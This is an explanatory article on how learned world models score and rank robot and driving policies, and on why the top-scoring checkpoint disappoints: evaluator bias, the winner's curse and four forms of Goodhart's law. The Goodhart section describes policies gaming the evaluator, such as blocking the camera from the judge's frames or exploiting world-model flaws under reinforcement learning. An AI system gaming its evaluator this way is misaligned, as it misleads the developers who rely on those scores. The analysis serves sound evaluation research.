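# Goodhart effects when robot and driving policies are selected with learned world models

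## How a learned simulator scores and ranks policies

A robot policy is a program that maps observations to actions. For a robot arm, the observations are mostly camera images and the actions are small movements of the gripper. For a self-driving car, the actions are steering and acceleration. Many recent policies for robot arms are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the eggplant into the pot", into actions.

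Developers measure a policy by running it many times and counting successes. Increasingly, they do some of these runs in a learned world model, which is trained on recorded data to predict what happens next given a robot's actions. They then keep the policy with the highest simulated score. The policies at the top of the ranking tend to be ones whose scores are too high, so the winner often does worse on the real machine than in simulation. Researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

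### Many candidates, few real trials

One training run yields many policies. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. The last checkpoint is not always the best. Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the mix of datasets, and the number of actions the policy outputs at once.

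The run settings in *RoboHarness* (2026), a comparison of robot control systems, show how specific these choices get. One of its policies, ABot-M0, is the checkpoint from training step 40,000. Another descends from OpenVLA, an openly released VLA policy, whose developers made 27 passes over the training data and dropped one dataset for the last third of training. Stopping earlier or keeping that dataset to the end would each have produced another candidate. Eight checkpoints per run, three learning rates and two data mixtures give 48 candidates.

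Real robot trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of world models as evaluators, cites 100 human hours for 2,500 OpenVLA rollouts, or 25 rollouts an hour. A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Someone has to watch the arm and put the objects back after each attempt. The objects never end up in quite the same place, so no two policies face identical conditions.

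*OpenVLA* (2024) reports 170 real rollouts per policy in its comparison on a WidowX robot arm. Testing 48 candidates this way would take 8,160 rollouts, or about 326 human hours, and the estimates would still be imprecise. With 170 independent rollouts per policy and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points for each measured rate and 5.4 for the difference between two policies. Detecting a true gap of five points at two standard errors takes about 800 rollouts per policy.

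Automation removes some of the labour of real-world testing. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, tested them on real robots at AutoEval, a set of stations where a separate policy resets the scene between trials. But the arms still move in real time, and each station runs one trial at a time.

Hand-built physics simulators are the older approach. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), their digital objects are expensive to prepare, and their physics engines simulate soft, deformable objects poorly. A world model that learns from video doesn't need these digital objects.

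### One rollout in WorldGym

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a good system to examine in detail because other groups now reuse it as a test bed. It combines a video model that predicts camera frames from robot actions with a second model that judges whether the robot completed the task. A learned world model and a success judge together make up an evaluator.

In the eggplant task, the rollout begins with one real photograph from the robot's camera, showing the arm, the eggplant and the pot. The policy receives this start frame and the written instruction, and outputs an action, which specifies how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. Some policies output a chunk of eight or ten actions at a time.

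The world model then takes the recent frames and the new actions and generates the next frames by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until an image remains. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), the first version of the WorldGym paper, describes a model that predicts a block of frames at once, because errors accumulate quickly when a model predicts one frame at a time over hundreds of steps. Blocks can also be too long, since blocks of nine frames gave better video than blocks of 19 in the paper's tests of different settings.

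The policy then receives the generated frames as if they had come from the camera and outputs its next action, which makes the rollout closed-loop. If the world model draws the eggplant two centimetres too far to the left, the policy reaches two centimetres too far to the left, and the next prediction starts from there. In describing the procedure, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes that the same policy can therefore take different actions in different world models.

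WorldGym's Bridge suite has 17 tabletop tasks, and the loop runs for 40 frames per rollout. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then receives frames 0, 20 and 40 with the instruction and labels the rollout a success or failure. The original used OpenAI's GPT-4o. WorldGym collects five labels per rollout and takes the majority. Each task has ten start frames with one rollout from each, so a policy's score on the suite is an average over 170 majority labels.

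These settings can vary. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* ran the same 17 tasks with three rollouts per start frame and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Changing the judge or the world model can change a policy's score even if the policy stays the same.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang also argue that one evaluator should serve for every policy. There are many tasks and policies but only one physical world, so a model can learn the physics they share from the pooled recordings of many different robots. This argument holds for the kinds of motion in the recordings, but when a policy moves the arm in ways nobody recorded, the model has to guess what would happen, and the policy's score depends on those guesses.

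Driving policies are evaluated in the same way, with a car's sensors in place of the robot's camera. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, reports that the developers of GAIA-3, a world model for driving, list policy evaluation among its uses. A system named OmniDreams generates the sensor data, while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

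### What a score consists of

Three quantities add up to the number that comes out of this loop:

evaluator score = true success rate + evaluator bias + sampling noise

or, for policy *i*, S*ᵢ* = p*ᵢ* + b*ᵢ* + e*ᵢ*.

The true success rate p is how often the policy would succeed across the real conditions of interest, such as different kitchens, objects and lighting. Sampling noise e comes from running a limited number of rollouts. If a policy succeeds in a fraction q of rollouts inside the evaluator, the noise over n independent rollouts has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n). For q = 0.5, that is 16 percentage points with 10 rollouts, 3.8 with 170 and 0.5 with 10,000. Simulated rollouts use computing time but need no human supervision, so a developer can make this noise as small as the computing budget allows.

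Evaluator bias b is the part of the error that remains however many simulated rollouts the developer runs. It can come from the world model, the judge and the start frames. Video models can "self-correct" failures into false successes, according to the abstract of *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, so the generated video may show a grasp when the gripper should have missed. Asking the judge five times and taking the majority verdict helps only when its verdicts vary, because voting can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time. Similarly, running a thousand rollouts from the same ten photographs gives a precise score only for those ten starting scenes.

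The bias would be zero if the judge made no mistakes, the start frames were representative, and the same actions produced the same distribution of trajectories in the world model as in the real environment. *WorldModelGym*, Reka's benchmark for world models, sets out the last condition. No current evaluator meets all three, though the size of their errors varies considerably.

For ranking, the size of the bias matters less than how much it differs between policies. When Quevedo, Liang and Yang tested GPT-4o on real videos of successful robot trials, it recognised 81% of them as successes. If missing the other 19% were an evaluator's only fault, a policy with a true success rate of 60% would score about 49%, and one with 50% would score about 41%. Both scores would be too low, but the policies would still be ranked correctly.

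Suppose instead that the world model overestimates the 60% policy's success rate by 5 points and the 50% policy's by 20, because the 50% policy moves in a way the model handles badly. The scores are then 65% and 70%, so the worse policy ranks first. This reversal of the real ranking is a value inversion, and running more rollouts will not correct it. For this reason, Ma and colleagues judge an evaluator mainly by how well simulated and real success rates correlate across policies, and less by how realistic its video looks.

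### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the broader, better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An evaluator score becomes a target as soon as a developer decides to keep whichever checkpoint scores highest.

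Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in 2019, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each. The robot examples here are illustrations.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure differs from the goal by some error. If 48 checkpoints are all about equally good, the one with the top score is mostly the one whose noise and bias happened to raise its score, so it will usually do worse on the real arm than that score predicts. Statisticians call the expected size of this overestimate the winner's curse.

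In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values of the measure. Suppose that among ordinary policies, faster ones succeed more often, both in the world model and in reality. The top-scoring policy may then move faster than anything in the model's training data. The model might generate a video of the gripper holding on to a cup that would fly out of it on the real arm.

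Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with what the developer wants, but increasing the proxy does not bring it about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length alone does not make answers more informative. A similar correlation could arise in robotics because human operators habitually pull the arm back after finishing a task. A judge that has learned this pattern scores policies higher when they pull the arm back, and selecting on those scores yields policies that do so without having finished the task.

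Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a motive to exploit the evaluator. A supplier who knows which evaluator a customer uses can tune a policy to the evaluator's blind spots, for example by making the arm block the camera's view of the object in the frames the judge will check.

A policy that learns such a trick during automated training, without anyone intending it, is harder to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates the measure, and did not consider its own models capable of that. Robotics researchers mostly avoid the question of intent by using "model exploitation" for any case where a policy gets a high score through errors in the learned model that do not carry over to reality.

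### Three strengths of selection

How much damage these mechanisms do depends on how hard the developer selects. The mildest case is comparing a few finished policies. WorldGym compared three on its Bridge tasks, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X. Nobody had tuned them to WorldGym, so tuning had not inflated their scores, and with only three policies, a large lucky error was unlikely to decide the result.

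Taking the best of many checkpoints is a stronger form of selection. The evaluator still has no influence on how the 48 checkpoints are trained and only ranks them. But with 48 candidates, it is much more likely that at least one has a large upward error in its score, and that checkpoint tends to rank first. The harm is limited because selection can only favor errors that some candidate already triggers.

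Optimising a policy against the evaluator can produce behaviour that no developer would have proposed as a candidate. World-Gymnast does this with reinforcement learning inside a world model, where the policy tries actions in simulation and training reinforces whatever earns reward. Each update moves the policy towards a higher simulated reward, whether the gain comes from better grasping or from a flaw in the generated video.

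Everyday practice often falls between the last two. A team may spend six months reading the scores, adjusting hyperparameters and retraining. In each round it only picks from a list of policies, but each list is built from the previous round's winners, so after enough rounds the team has optimised against the evaluator by hand.

A learned simulator can rank policies correctly in tests and still misrank them under stronger selection. Quevedo and colleagues report that WorldGym preserves the relative rankings of policies across versions, sizes and training checkpoints, which is good evidence for those comparisons. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that such agreement depends on the policies in the test. If developers tuned the simulator on checkpoints they already knew, it may misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw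 in the model, and strong selection tends to produce such policies.

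## The errors that learned evaluators make

The direct way to test an evaluator is to run the same policies inside it and on a real robot, then compare the two sets of scores. Researchers usually summarise the comparison with three numbers. Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. Spearman correlation does the same with the policies' ranks. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes, for each policy, the largest real gap in success rate between it and any policy that the evaluator puts in the wrong order relative to it. These gaps are then averaged over all policies, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

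None of the three detects an error that shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

### Good rankings with the wrong rates

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger comparisons of simulated and real robot trials, with more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. Google DeepMind's robotics team took Veo 2, a general text-to-video model, and trained it further on robot recordings to predict what four cameras will see when a two-armed robot follows a given sequence of poses. They then tested eight versions of one VLA policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. The tasks covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with misspelt or translated instructions. Each simulated rollout began from the first camera frames of a real scene and lasted eight seconds,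 and people judged the outcome.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its scores increased roughly linearly with the real ones, but its success rates were lower than the real rates. A developer could probably have used it to choose a good version, but would have underestimated real performance by treating its scores as forecasts.

The team also tested scenes unlike the training data. They used an image-editing model to add a soft toy as a distraction, change the background with a coloured cloth, or put in an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that toys would affect performance least, the background more and a new object most, and the real trials largely agreed (r = 0.86, MMRV = 0.06). The simulator's absolute success rates were again too low.

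*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used existing real trials from RoboArena, a distributed real-robot benchmark, instead of running new ones. It tested eight openly released policies inside a world model, in 30-second rollouts that started from the opening camera frames of RoboArena episodes. The 4,186 rollouts took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The correlation with the RoboArena leaderboard was r = 0.989, and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.976, so the simulated ranking was about one swap away from the real one.

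The correlation of 0.989 is with a score from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. When the team used plain success rates instead, r fell to 0.901 and the Spearman correlation to 0.922. Both values of r are also uncertain because they are based on only eight policies. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is 0.94 to 0.998 for the r of 0.989 and 0.54 to 0.98 for the r of 0.901.

The graded score does better than a yes/no score because the world model sometimes ruins a rollout halfway through. An object may dissolve when the gripper touches it, and a yes/no judge has to count that as a policy failure. Under the 0–5 rubric, a rollout in which the video breaks down at the moment of contact gets 3 points, and one in which the arm only comes close to the object gets 2. This is reasonable for comparing eight finished policies. Under heavy selection, it could favour policies that touch objects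 in ways the model can't render over policies that only come close.

The success judge, GPT-4o, adds its own errors. On about 100 rollouts that people also scored, its scores averaged about one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

Ma and colleagues compared GigaWorld-1, the evaluator they built, with entries from a public competition on four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. The competition entries often overestimated success, the opposite of Veo's error, because their videos looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's estimates were closer to the real success rates, though its developers still list optimism about failures that involve contact as a problem to solve.

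That comparison plots success rates for tasks and their steps, such as grasping the banana and then placing it in the basket. It tests whether the evaluator can tell hard tasks from easy ones, which doesn't establish that it can tell two checkpoints apart. It also shows that an evaluator can either overestimate or underestimate success rates on average, so a developer can't correct a new evaluator using the average error measured on another.

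### When the ground truth is another simulator

Some of the highest correlations in this literature do not involve a real robot. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. They report r = 0.99 between policies' success rates in PrimeSim and in LIBERO, a hand-built physics simulator. This shows that a video model can reproduce a physics engine's results.

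How far PrimeSim's agreement with LIBERO carries over to a real robot depends on how well LIBERO's success rates track the real robot's. Suppose those two correlated at 0.7. PrimeSim's correlation with the real robot could then lie between 0.59 and 0.79, even though PrimeSim matches LIBERO almost perfectly.

Jeon and colleagues ran a test with a similar limit. They edited RoboArena's opening frames to look like spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels and other places where robot trials are hard to run, and kept 746 of the edited scenes. The policies' scores in these scenes still correlated with the RoboArena leaderboard at r = 0.970. But the leaderboard comes from the original scenes, and the test included no real trials in the edited settings. It shows that the editing left the simulated ranking mostly unchanged, and the policies might well rank differently in a real mine. The Veo team's rebuilt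 scenes are better evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the real trials took place in physical copies of the simulated scenes.

One advantage of using a simulator as ground truth is that researchers can reset it to exactly the same state and try a slightly different action, which isn't possible with a tabletop full of loose objects. This helps them find where a world model goes wrong, but a simulator is less useful for certifying that the model's scores hold on hardware.

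### Grasps that should have failed

Much of the data for robot world models consists of demonstrations where a person steers the arm and usually succeeds. In these recordings, an object between closing fingers nearly always rises with the gripper. A model can learn that pattern without learning the conditions it depends on, which would explain why video models sometimes show missed grasps as successes.

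Davies and colleagues describe a related fault, in which the arm does not move as commanded but the scene responds as though it had. Other errors can have the opposite effect, turning a real success into a simulated failure. In the RoboWorld videos, objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape after contact, and in one Veo rollout a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

The two kinds of mistake have different effects on the score. Let *p* be a policy's true success rate, *f* the share of its true successes that the evaluator shows as failures, and *g* the share of its true failures that the evaluator shows as successes. Ignoring sampling noise,

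evaluator score = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*.

Suppose an evaluator scores a fraction *f* of real successes as failures and a fraction *g* of real failures as successes. If both are 15%, a policy with a true success rate of 80% scores 71%, and one with a true rate of 20% scores 29%. The evaluator underrates the strong policy and overrates the weak one, but still ranks them correctly. If *f* is large and *g* small, most scores come out too low, as they did with Veo. A large *g* makes the evaluator too optimistic, as Ma and colleagues found with the competition entries.

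The order is reliable only if *f* and *g* are the same for every policy, and there are reasons to expect them to differ. Some failures are easy to simulate, such as reaching for the wrong object, which is a large movement that involves no delicate contact. When the Veo team asked a policy to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it went for a banana instead, and the simulated video showed this clearly. RoboWorld likewise reproduced a policy's real-world tendency to choose the wrong object. A grasp that misses narrowly, however, depends on the contact physics that these models handle worst. A policy that fails mainly through near misses is therefore likely to have a higher *g* than one that fails by going to the wrong object.

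A small difference in *g*, the share of failures that the evaluator scores as successes, is enough for a value inversion, in which the worse policy gets the higher score. For example, if two checkpoints have true success rates of 60% and 58%, and *f*, the share of successes scored as failures, is 10% for both, then a *g* of 10% for the first and 14% for the second gives them scores of 58.0% and 58.1%.

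One remedy is to train the model on more failures. Ma and colleagues built the WMBench benchmark from 2,989 recorded trajectories. About half come from policies' own attempts, including both successes and failures, and the rest come from human operators. The split between training and test data deliberately keeps successes and failures that look alike, so that a model has to learn the difference. GigaWorld-1 can generate spills as well as clean placements. But the benchmark's protocol gives the competition entrants this training data too, and several of their models still predicted too many successes, so including failures does not seem to be sufficient. GigaWorld-1 also differs from those models in its design and its much larger training set, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the failures.

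Counterfactual tests check for invented contact more directly. WorldSimProbe, a set of tests built on LIBERO, includes motions in which the gripper never touches the object, and checks that the world model predicts no change to the object. PrimeSim scored 85.7 on this test, against 77.5 for the best of five other models and 57.8 for the weakest. Before the evaluation, Davies and colleagues had added policies' own attempts, perturbed versions of those attempts, and scenes with randomly replaced objects to PrimeSim's training data, but they credit the result to training the model's memory on its own generated video. Both could have contributed, and the scores do not separate their effects.

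### Whether the video follows the actions

An evaluator can also fail by responding too weakly to the policy's actions. In the extreme case, a model generates a still image whatever the actions are, and so gives every policy the same score. Some standard measures of video quality reward even this failure.

Ma and colleagues discovered this by having annotators grade the competition entries by hand. Over 100 teams had entered, and the researchers chained 324,000 short generated segments into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments each, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Annotators graded each episode from 0 to 3. Episodes that ended the way the real trial had ended got a 2 or 3, and those with the wrong outcome got a 0 or 1. Within each pair of grades, the better-looking videos got the higher one.

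The researchers checked which automatic measures predicted these grades across entries. The best was subject consistency, which tracks whether objects keep their appearance from frame to frame (r = 0.88). Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45, because a frozen video scores very well on it. A vision-language model's ratings of how physically realistic the contact looks had a correlation of −0.11. A team that chose its evaluator by background consistency would therefore tend to choose a bad one, a Goodhart effect that occurs before any policy is selected.

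The same caution applies to GigaWorld-1's headline result, a 14.9% improvement over a strong general-purpose video model. The improvement is in an average of six video measures, which rose from 0.595 to 0.683. One of the six, semantic alignment, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human grades. The closed-loop comparison of success rates is better evidence that GigaWorld-1's scores are closer to reality.

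The way actions are fed into a video model affects how closely the generated video follows them. Ma and colleagues tested several methods on the same small model and scored how well the generated arm tracked the real arm's path (higher is better). The model scored 0.158 with no action input and 0.162 when it received the actions as extra tokens through its attention layers. Drawing the planned motion as an image aligned with the camera's pixels, and attaching it to the video throughout generation, raised the score to 0.353.

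Long rollouts add another problem, because the model has to continue from its own imperfect frames. Training it on such frames helps, but if it trains only on them, the recorded actions start from generated scenes that differ from the ones the operator was acting in, and the model learns a weaker link between actions and outcomes. Jeon and colleagues found that two methods of this kind produced plausible video that followed the actions less well. Their own method replaces only some of the recorded context with frames that the model has partly cleaned up itself. Leaving out the recorded part raised the error of the wrist-camera video from 231 to 294 on a standard measure of video distance.

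Errors still grow with time. In a 40-second test by Ma and colleagues, a model with a memory of earlier frames reproduced the real video much better than the same model without one, but its pixel accuracy fell from 19.8 decibels in the first eight seconds to 17.4 in the last eight. So a slow policy is judged on worse video than a fast one. If two checkpoints finish a task at different speeds, part of the gap between their scores may come from the simulator.

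### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

A short calculation shows how much a correlation depends on the policies in the comparison. Suppose an evaluator's errors vary between policies with a standard deviation of *d* points, and the policies' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of *s* points. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, then

r = *s* / √(*s*² + *d*²).

An error shared by all the policies cancels out of this formula, which is why Veo's predictions could be too pessimistic and still rank the policies well. In the table, only the policies change, while the evaluator stays the same, with *d* fixed at 3 points. The last column assumes that the true rates and the errors are normally distributed.

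| Standard deviation of true success rates | Correlation r | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.99 | 95% |
| 10 points | 0.96 | 91% |
| 5 points | 0.86 | 83% |
| 2 points | 0.55 | 69% |
| 1 point | 0.32 | 60% |

Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order. The first row resembles a comparison of policies from different laboratories, where some policies hardly work. The fourth resembles a comparison of late checkpoints from one training run, the comparison developers most often want help with. Under the same assumptions, r is also the fraction of the possible improvement that selection captures. With r = 0.55, deploying the top-scoring checkpoint gains a little over half of what selecting with a perfect evaluator would, and the winner's score will overstate its true rate by more than the average candidate's score does (the winner's curse).

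By the formula, RoboWorld's r = 0.989 means the policies' scores were spread about 6.7 times as widely as the evaluator's errors, but it doesn't give the size of either spread. The errors could have a spread of 3 points and the scores 20, or the errors 1.5 and the scores 10, and a developer choosing between close checkpoints needs to know which.

These studies compared few policies. WorldGym compared three on the Bridge tasks. Choromanski and colleagues ranked eight versions of one policy in familiar scenes and five in the altered ones, and Jeon and colleagues ranked eight separate policies. A developer choosing among 48 checkpoints needs an evaluator to make much finer distinctions than any of these tests required.

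How far apart the policies were matters as much. In the Veo study, if each of the eight policy versions had one real trial for each of the 80 combinations, the standard error of its real success rate was up to 5.6 percentage points. A strong linear relationship could hardly have appeared unless the versions differed by clearly more than that. They did not differ that much when the task involved an unfamiliar object. Every version then had a low success rate, and the researchers found the versions harder to tell apart.

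The noise in real trials also makes it difficult to check an evaluator on candidates with similar success rates. If the true rates of several checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points and the developer runs 80 real trials on each, even a perfect evaluator would show a correlation of only about 0.34 with the measured rates. Reducing the noise in each measured rate to one point takes about 2,500 trials per checkpoint, or 20,000 for eight checkpoints. At the 25 rollouts an hour reported for OpenVLA, that would take someone 800 hours.

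MMRV behaves differently but also needs careful interpretation. If the real success rates of eight checkpoints lie within 6 percentage points of each other, their MMRV can't exceed 0.06, even if the evaluator ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The low value correctly reflects that choosing the wrong checkpoint loses at most 6 points, but it doesn't show that the evaluator is better than a random pick.

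Checkpoints from one run also tend to differ in small ways, such as a slightly earlier grip or a different approach angle. One of WorldSimProbe's five tests measures whether a world model responds correctly to small and large changes in the robot's actions. PrimeSim came first in the other four tests but scored 70.2 on this one, against 77.0 for a model called LingBot-VA.

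## Why the top-scoring policy disappoints

The winner's curse, the expected overestimate in the top score, appears even when an evaluator's scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies it in business decisions. When a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, the paper calculates how far that project falls short of its estimate on average.

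### The overestimate in unbiased scores

An estimate is unbiased if repeating it many times would give the right answer on average. Suppose that every policy's score is unbiased. Let *k* be the policy with the highest score S, and *m* the policy with the highest true success rate p. Then

Sₖ − pₖ ≥ Sₖ − pₘ ≥ Sₘ − pₘ.

The first step holds because no policy has a higher true rate than *m*, and the second because no policy has a higher score than *k*. Policy *m* doesn't depend on the scores, so its overestimate, on the right, averages zero. The winner's overestimate is at least as large every time, so its average can't be negative, and it is positive if a worse policy has any chance of outscoring the best one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which makes no assumption about the shape of the errors or their independence.

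The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler calculated its expected size for equally good alternatives whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. It was 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two alternatives, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. So if three checkpoints all succeed 60% of the time and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will average about 64%.

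When the candidates' true values are further apart, the best one is selected more often and the overestimate shrinks. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values were one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the best alternative was selected 73% of the time and the expected overestimate was 0.54 standard deviations. When they were two standard deviations apart, it was selected 92% of the time and the overestimate was 0.21. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

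Published tests that compare a few clearly different policies will show much less of the winner's curse than a developer sees when choosing among nearly identical checkpoints.

### The formulas for normally distributed errors

A simple model of checkpoint selection treats each part of a score as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The true success rates have mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The evaluator bias has mean zero and standard deviation *d* across checkpoints, and the sampling noise has mean zero and standard deviation *v*. The scores then have a standard deviation of

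T = √(*s*² + *d*² + *v*²).

Let *c* be the expected highest value among N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.75 for 200. The formulas for the winner are:

- expected score = μ + *c*T
- expected true success rate = μ + *cs*²/T
- expected gap between the two = *c*(*d*² + *v*²)/T

The first formula follows from the definition of *c*, because the scores are N draws with standard deviation T. The second comes from regression to the mean. Among checkpoints with the same score, the average true rate exceeds μ by only a fraction *s*²/T² of the score's lead over μ. The rest of that lead is error, which gives the third formula.

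The gap is the sum of *cd*²/T from evaluator bias and *cv*²/T from sampling noise. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance, so a source with twice the standard deviation of the other adds four times as much to the winner's overestimate.

Smith and Winkler's proof assumes unbiased estimates, but an evaluator's score for a particular checkpoint is biased. The formulas still apply because the developer doesn't know beforehand which checkpoints the evaluator overrates. To the developer, each checkpoint's bias is as unpredictable as a random draw, even though it would be the same in every evaluation.

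### Fifty checkpoints

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 50 checkpoints whose true success rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The evaluator's bias varies across checkpoints with a standard deviation of 8 points. The developer runs 100 simulated rollouts per checkpoint, which adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points.

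The variances of the true rate, evaluator bias and sampling noise are 25, 64 and 24. They add up to 113, so T, the square root of that sum, is 10.6 points. The winner's expected score is 60 + 2.25 × 10.6, or about 84%, but its expected true rate is 60 + 2.25 × 25 / 10.6, or about 65%. Of the 19-point gap, about 13.5 points come from evaluator bias and 5 from sampling noise.

The table repeats the calculation for 10 and 200 checkpoints. The last column gives the gap with unlimited rollouts, which would remove the sampling noise and leave the bias. Small differences between columns come from rounding.

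| Checkpoints | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Gap | Part from bias | Part from noise | Gap with unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.4% | 63.6% | 12.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 83.9% | 65.3% | 18.6 | 13.5 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| 200 | 89.2% | 66.5% | 22.7 | 16.5 | 6.2 | 18.6 |

Going from 10 checkpoints to 200 raises the winner's score by about 13 points but its true success rate by only about 3. In this example *s*²/T² is 0.22, so only about 2 of every 10 points by which a checkpoint outscores the average reflect a higher true success rate. A developer who knew the three spreads could multiply each checkpoint's lead by 0.22 to estimate how far its true success rate exceeds the average. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

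Extra rollouts would help little here. Running ten times as many per checkpoint, an extra 45,000 in total, would raise the winner's true rate from 65.3% to 65.9%, and unlimited rollouts would raise it to 66.0%. Reducing the spread of the evaluator's bias from 8 points to 4, while keeping the original 100 rollouts per checkpoint, would raise it to 67.0% and cut the gap from 18.6 points to 11.2.

Selection is still useful even though the winner's curse makes the top score misleading. The winner's true rate of 65.3% is 5.3 points higher than that of a checkpoint picked at random. A perfect evaluator would find a checkpoint with a true rate of about 71.2%, so the regret, the true performance lost by not deploying the best candidate, is about 6 points. In this model, a higher score always implies a higher expected true rate, so adding candidates never makes the expected result worse. That depends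 on the normal distribution and can fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning very large errors are fairly common.

The result depends on how much the checkpoints' true rates differ. If the standard deviation of those rates is 2 points instead of 5, the winner's expected score falls only from 83.9% to 81.6%, but its expected true rate falls to 60.9%, and the developer gains less than one point from the selection. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, because a spread of about 10 points in the scores could come mostly from real differences or almost entirely from bias.

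### Success rates near 100%

The normal distribution has no upper limit, but success rates cannot exceed 100%. In the example with 200 checkpoints, the formulas give about a 2% chance that the winning score exceeds 100%, which is small enough to ignore. The problem grows with the average success rate. With a mean true rate of 85%, the same spreads of true rates and bias, and 100 rollouts for each of 200 checkpoints, the formulas would give the winner an expected score of about 113%.

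Near a 100% success rate, the gap is smaller than the formula predicts, because an evaluator can't overrate a 95% policy by more than 5 points. Sampling noise also shrinks, from 4.9 points at a 60% success rate to 3.0 at 90%. The 5-point noise in the 50-checkpoint example is slightly too high, since the winner's noise is smaller than average.

The smaller gap doesn't make selection more reliable, because when the average is high, many checkpoints will score 100% or close to it, and the evaluator can't rank those that tie. The developer then picks among them more or less at random. A harder set of tasks would separate the checkpoints again. The same model can use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in the calculation, since they have no upper limit.

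### Errors that checkpoints share

The 50-checkpoint example assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent across checkpoints, which is unlikely within a single training run. Checkpoints saved at steps 40,000 and 41,000 have nearly the same parameters and move the arm in nearly the same way, so an evaluator that overrates one will probably overrate the other.

Smith and Winkler explain the effect of shared errors with a company choosing between two projects of equal value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company then picks a project with a high estimate, so the average overestimate is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero.

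Suppose that three quarters of the variance of the bias comes from a part shared by all 50 checkpoints in the run. This part raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. The part that differs between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected gap then falls from 18.6 points to 11.2 and the winner's true rate rises to 67.0%, the same improvement as halving the spread of the bias would give.

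The shared part of the error still affects the forecast. In this example, its standard deviation is about 7 points, and comparing checkpoints from the same run cannot reveal it. It averages out over many training runs, but a developer with one run could find that the winner falls short by 4 points or by 18. If the developer compares checkpoints from several runs with different data mixtures, the shared part differs between runs and so affects selection. All the policies from one run may then rank higher because the world model overrates the way they move.

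Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to have similar true success rates, which makes the best one harder to identify. If the spreads of the true rates and the bias were both half as large, at 2.5 and 4 points, the top-scoring checkpoint would score 75.3% in the world model but have a true success rate of 62.1%. More than half of this 13-point gap would come from sampling noise, so extra rollouts would help more than in the original example.

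### A constant offset

A constant offset, roughly as in the Veo simulator, changes the winner's score but not the ranking. If every score in the 50-checkpoint example were 20 points too low, the winner would score about 64% and truly achieve about 65%. The forecast would look accurate only because the offset nearly canceled the upward bias from picking the highest score. With the same offset, the winner's score would be about 7 points too low with 10 checkpoints and about 3 points too high with 200.

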